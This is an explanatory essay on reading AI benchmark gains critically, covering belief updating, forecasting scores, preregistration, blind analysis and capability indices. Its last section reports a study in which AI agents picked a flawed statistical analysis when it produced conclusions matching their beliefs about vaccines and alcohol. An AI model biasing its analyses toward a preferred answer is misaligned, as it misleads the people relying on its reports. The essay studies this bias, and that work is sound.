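| Original questions, new prompt for both models, several runs | Learning, contamination | 64% | 0.94 bits |
| A larger set of new questions, original prompts | Learning, elicitation | 26% | 0.83 bits |
| Original questions, original prompts, several runs | Learning, elicitation, contamination | 75% | 0.80 bits |
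| New questions, new prompt for both models | Learning | 15% | 0.61 bits |

The best option is to rerun the original benchmark with the new prompt for both models, which also takes little work because nobody has to write more questions. If the gain remained, the probability of contamination would rise to 77% and that of learning to 23%, and a large set of new questions could then distinguish between the two. If the gain disappeared, the probability of luck would rise to 68% and that of elicitation to 32%.

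People with different starting beliefs would still disagree. Someone who began 80% sure of general learning, with 10% on elicitation and 5% on each of the others, would end up 52% sure. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a 10-point gain could consist of two points of learning and eight of contamination. It also gives no probability to any explanation the researcher left off the list.

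Under Bayes' rule, the order in which results arrive doesn't affect the conclusion, but it often affects people's judgements. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports an experiment in which undergraduates and academics gave too much weight to whichever study they read last. It recommends imagining the results in reverse order. A researcher who saw a 10-point gain on a public benchmark and then a 2-point gain on new questions would ask what they would have concluded if the 2-point gain had come first.

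Even trained scientists tend to revise their beliefs too little. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asked 1,096 psychologists how likely it was that certain published effects were more than trivial. They answered again at least a year later, after seeing the results of large repeat studies. When the new evidence was unfavourable, average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, but Bayesian updating from their own starting beliefs would have lowered it to 5%. When the evidence was favourable, confidence rose from 68% to 80%, but Bayesian updating would have raised it to 97%.

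Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because the calculation assumes that people trusted the repeat studies as direct tests of the original claims. But psychologists who gave those studies the highest ratings for quality and similarity to the originals also revised their beliefs too little. McDiarmid found no sign that people with a personal stake in an effect were generally more resistant to evidence against it. Self-rated experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning revised their beliefs no more than others did, so knowing about these biases may do little to prevent them.

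### Asking about the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a possible remedy for bias five years after the experiment on the death penalty. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the reverse. Asking this question reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

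A developer could likewise ask whether the prompt and the handling of unfinished answers would still seem right if the benchmark score had fallen by 10 points instead of rising. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a more demanding exercise, in which people write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

Later tests of such methods have had mixed results. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and never find the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 7 would expose it, because that set fits too. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* found that people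 trained to use opposites solved the puzzle significantly more often. Running more benchmarks of the kind a model has practised is like trying 8, 10, 12, because good scores may not expose a mistaken belief about what the model has learned.

In a simulated police investigation, asking 293 participants to try to disprove their beliefs did not help them judge an innocent suspect more accurately. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* suggests that the instructions may have been too brief to change how people think. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite would make people rely less on a supplier's past performance. It reports modest effects of about 0.3 standard deviations on some ratings and none on others. These effects would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

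Considering the opposite takes a few minutes, but it can make a good judgement worse. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, it may work by making people feel less certain or split the difference between two possibilities. That helps people who are overconfident, but a researcher who was right to be 90% sure of a gain would become less accurate by moving towards 50%.

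### Instructions to look at both sides

Reviewers could be required to gather evidence for and against a gain before judging it. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) recommend this for people who interpret machine-learning results. They cite an experiment in which balanced instructions reduced one-sided reasoning from 50% to 27.5%.

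The original experiment supports a narrower claim. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, had 86 students write an essay about a proposal to make everyone at their university study mathematics for two years. Nearly all disliked the idea, but half had to argue for it. They could read eight short arguments on each side. Some could read as many as they wished, while others had to read enough for a balanced understanding. An essay counted as one-sided only if it left out the other side completely.

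| Side the student argued for | Essays that ignored the other side, free reading | With balanced instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Against the requirement (their own view) | 56% | 11% |
| For the requirement | 43% | 43% |
| All students | 50% | 27.5% |

All of the improvement came from students defending their own view. That is encouraging for benchmark research, since developers usually argue for what they believe, but each of these groups had only about 20 students. The experiment also measured whether essays mentioned the other side, often to rebut it, not whether students reached a more accurate conclusion. A developer could likewise add a paragraph on contamination to a paper and remain just as sure that the model had learned.

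All but one of the students had read something from the other side. The difference appeared in their notes, and 79% of those who noted nothing from the other side also left it out of their essays. A research team might therefore do better to write down evidence against a gain as it works than to add a limitations section at the end. More elaborate advice can backfire. In a second experiment, Wolfe and Britt gave students a text explaining that a good argument needs more than facts, which made strong writers less one-sided but weak writers more one-sided.

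Kliegr and colleagues also suggest delaying the final judgement and reporting counts as well as percentages. Writing "21 of 30" instead of "70%" makes it easier to see how small a test was. People are poor at allowing for sample size. In one problem, a large and a small hospital each record the days on which more than 60% of newborns are boys. Only 22% of participants realised that the small hospital would have more such days. However, Kliegr and colleagues based their suggestions on general psychology. They had not run experiments on machine-learning results, so they called for some.

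### Writing down a forecast and scoring it

People who know a result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. A written forecast prevents this. The Brier score, which showed how far off the NeurIPS authors were, can measure how accurate a researcher's forecasts are.

Suppose three researchers forecast whether each of five gains will hold up, and agree in advance that this means at least half of the gain must appear on new questions. Three gains hold up and two fail. Ana gave every gain a 90% chance, so her score is

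$$\frac{3\times(0.9-1)^2 + 2\times(0.9-0)^2}{5} = \frac{0.03+1.62}{5} = 0.33$$

| Researcher | Forecast for the three gains that held up | Forecast for the two that failed | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 80% | 30% | 0.06 |

Ben was right about how often gains hold up but could not tell which ones would. Chloe could, and scored much better. Ana would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

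The score also rewards honesty. If a gain has a true chance $p$ of holding up and someone forecasts $q$, their expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Forecasters can't change the first term on the right, so they do best by making $q$ equal to $p$. Someone who believes the probability is 60% but reports 90% adds 0.09 to their expected score.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in forecasting tournaments on world politics. Everyone in those tournaments received scores, so the result is evidence for the training but doesn't show that scoring alone improves judgement.

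Before the repeat studies came out, some of McDiarmid's psychologists also wrote down how they would react to various results. They changed their views slightly more than they had predicted. McDiarmid's tests compared their forecasts with their later beliefs, and did not establish that writing the forecasts improved their judgement.

Forecasting takes little time, but a researcher needs dozens of forecasts because luck can easily decide a score based on five. Forecasting also fails if the question is vague. A researcher who predicts that "the gain will generalise" can later choose whichever test makes the prediction true.

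### Fixing choices before the result

Preregistration applies the same idea to a whole study. Before testing, a team publishes its hypothesis, benchmark, prompts, number of runs and rules for handling unfinished answers. In the addition benchmark, a rule published in advance would have stopped the programmer from excluding unfinished answers after seeing the scores.

Evidence from other fields suggests that committing to a test before seeing the results matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before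 anyone knows the results. Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. Later heart trials may have tested less effective treatments, and researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.

Machine-learning researchers tried something similar at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers assessed proposals before the authors ran the experiments. The workshops showed that the procedure is practical, but they had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether it made claims more accurate.

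Preregistration takes time and makes it harder to follow up surprises, although researchers can still report unplanned findings if they label them as such. It is also easier to get around in AI than in most large medical trials, because a team may be able to run a benchmark in an hour, find the version that works, and only then register a plan to test it. Preregistration also does not fix a bad comparison. If a team registers a poor prompt for the old model, the baseline will still be too low.

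### Hiding the result from the analyst

Blind analysis lets researchers make decisions after the data arrive without seeing how those decisions affect the result. Particle physicists sometimes have a computer add a secret number to their measurement and remove it only when they have finished checking for errors. For a benchmark, a colleague could randomly relabel the old and new models "A" and "B". The researchers would then settle how to read unclear answers and which technical failures to exclude before learning which model was which.

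Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues compared the two methods by having 120 teams answer the same questions about religion and well-being. Of these teams, 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 developed theirs on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and in fewer ways when they did. Both methods took about the same time. The experiment does not show that the blinded teams' answers were closer to the truth.

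Some AI evaluations already hide some information from participants. METR's maintainers did not know which code changes people had written, and Kaggle's organisers keep a final test set that entrants cannot see. But no published experiment appears to have given blinded and unblinded teams the same benchmark gain to analyse.

A blinded analyst may guess which model is which from its writing style. Blinding also makes teams check results more evenly, but not more thoroughly. A surprising result can be a clue that something went wrong, and a blinded team loses that clue, so it has to check every result equally hard.

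### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. The dispute over random rewards would have suited this method, because both sides could have chosen the prompts together and tested every model in the same way.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a broader question about AI. In 2023 it brought together 22 experts and experienced forecasters, some worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and others sceptical. They spent weeks looking for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Afterwards, the worried group still put the risk at about 20% and the sceptics at about 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the most useful questions they found would, on average, narrow that gap by only about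 one percentage point.

The participants learned that near-term events could explain little of their disagreement, but the exercise did not measurably improve either group's forecast. The method should work better for disputes over a benchmark gain, because the two sides could run the deciding test within days. It still requires people who may distrust each other to cooperate, and the losing side can still blame the test, although a written agreement makes that more embarrassing.

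### From a score to a justified claim

A well-run study can still end in a claim that is too broad. To prevent this, Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state exactly what they want to conclude, list the conditions that would make the conclusion follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

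They apply it to the claim that lower error rates on ImageNet show progress in recognising images. The claim has to hold for new photographs of the same kind, then for other image benchmarks, and finally for image recognition as a whole. On newly collected photographs, scores dropped less for more recent models, which counts against the idea that researchers had simply tuned their models to the old test. When other researchers tested 16 models trained on ImageNet on different image tasks, the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet.

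The scoring rule is less reliable. About a fifth of ImageNet's photographs have more than one reasonable label, but the benchmark accepts only one. To allow for this, a model gets five guesses and needs only one to match. It can therefore get full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but it gets no marks for guessing two other breeds of schnauzer and three objects that are in the picture.

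Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at recognising images, but not about how often a model will be wrong outside ImageNet. A developer would therefore replace "our model now gets 5% of images wrong" with "our model is probably better than the previous one at recognising images".

The procedure also helps researchers avoid reading too much into failure. In a 2017 competition, 160 statistical models tried to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. Before concluding that these outcomes can't be predicted, a researcher would have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the survey had missed something important. Anyone who took the failed olympiad proofs of March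 2025 as a permanent limit on AI also failed to rule out other explanations.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, ask evaluators to state what they mean by ability. For example, the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A plain average counts a wrong answer as one lost mark, while a model of separate skills would treat it as a sign that the AI may lack at least one of them. The same answers can therefore support different conclusions. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would record and defend such assumptions.

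Both proposals take expertise and effort, and Freiesleben and Zezulka say that broader claims need more conditions and more evidence. Their case studies show how the procedure works but don't test whether researchers who follow it make fewer mistakes. A team that wants a particular answer could still collect evidence selectively in the third step, which would make its conclusion look more rigorous than it was.

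### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Developers stop using benchmarks once they become too easy, so tracking the whole field requires comparing models that were never tested on the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Some models were tested on several of these benchmarks, and their scores show which benchmarks are harder. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks.

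The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, it places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 on the index would score 50%. Models at 160, 170 and 180 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. Three equal steps on the index therefore produce gains of 23, 15 and 7 points, so a shrinking benchmark gain does not mean that progress on the index has slowed.

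*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, we cannot assume that each ten-point step is an equal improvement in ability, or use the data to judge whether progress is speeding up.

The objection has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have index values of 150, 160 and 170. We could replace each value $C$ with

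$$C' = 2^{(C-150)/10}$$

The models would then be at 1, 2 and 4. If we also rewrite the formula for expected scores to match, the new scale predicts the same result as the old one on every benchmark. Progress is steady on the old scale and accelerating on the new one, and we can't use benchmark scores to determine which is right.

A sudden acceleration in a long, steady trend on the same scale would still need explaining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the method to detect such accelerations. But the scale itself could cause one, for example if new benchmarks happen to test skills that recent models were trained on. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt, and its list of improvements includes making scores more comparable and detecting gradual accelerations.

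Combining benchmarks also takes a lot of data and can hide important differences. If developers train for many of the tests at once, the index will rise along with the test scores. Two models with nearly the same index value can do quite different work, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did on Epoch AI's own tasks. Epoch describes an index value as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The index is safest as a rough ranking. To judge the size of an improvement, a reader needs a measure that is meaningful on its own, such as the share of freelance projects a model completes or the hours it saves.

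### Would AI reviewers be less biased?

An AI reviewer can have strong beliefs about what a result ought to show, even though it does not need a publication or a grant and can check every prompt and answer without getting tired. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested four AI agents in 1,800 runs on medicine, elections and international conflict. Within each subject, the agents received the same numbers under different labels.

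The medical task had 20,000 invented patient records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records labelled the exposure as drinking alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". In separate questions, all four agents had rated alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely. The correct analysis of these records showed that the exposure caused harm. A tempting but flawed analysis, which adjusted for medical visits and medicines recorded after the exposure, made the harm look smaller. Yang then created a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the same flawed analysis made it look harmful.

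| Agent | Chose the flawed analysis when it hid real harm (alcohol / vaccine) | Chose it when it created false harm (alcohol / vaccine) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the flawed method more for the vaccine when it made the vaccine look safe, and more for alcohol when it made alcohol look dangerous. Claude showed only the first half of this pattern. It also kept working longer after an unwelcome result. After running the correct analysis and finding harm, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands if the label was the vaccine and 1.1 if it was alcohol. People who check disappointing scores harder than pleasing ones behave similarly.

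An agent may reasonably need more evidence to believe that a vaccine causes cancer, but its beliefs about vaccines don't justify changing its method depending on the answer. Yang still calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, partly because the pattern was weaker in the other two subjects than in medicine. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more consistent than the others and often applied the same rule whatever the result, though the label still affected its conclusions about elections.

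Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccine runs but did not close it. With the original task, GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when the instructions also stressed that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. A gap of 54 percentage points remained, even though both versions used identical numbers.

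These agents analysed data and did not review benchmark results, so nobody knows whether they would favour explanations that make AI look better. But automatic judges were far too generous on the freelance projects, which is another reason for caution. A panel of several models might not help, because Yang's four agents shared the same beliefs about alcohol and vaccines, and voting does not correct an error that every model makes.

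One practical advantage of AI reviewers is that their bias is easy to measure. A model can review the same report hundreds of times with no memory of earlier reviews, whereas a person who has read a report cannot forget it and start again. The tester could change the benchmark's name between reviews, or swap the names of the old and new models. If the verdicts changed, the labels would be responsible. A reviewer that attributed every gain to learning would pass this check, so the tester should also include gains with known causes, such as a higher score from a model that nobody had trained between the two tests.
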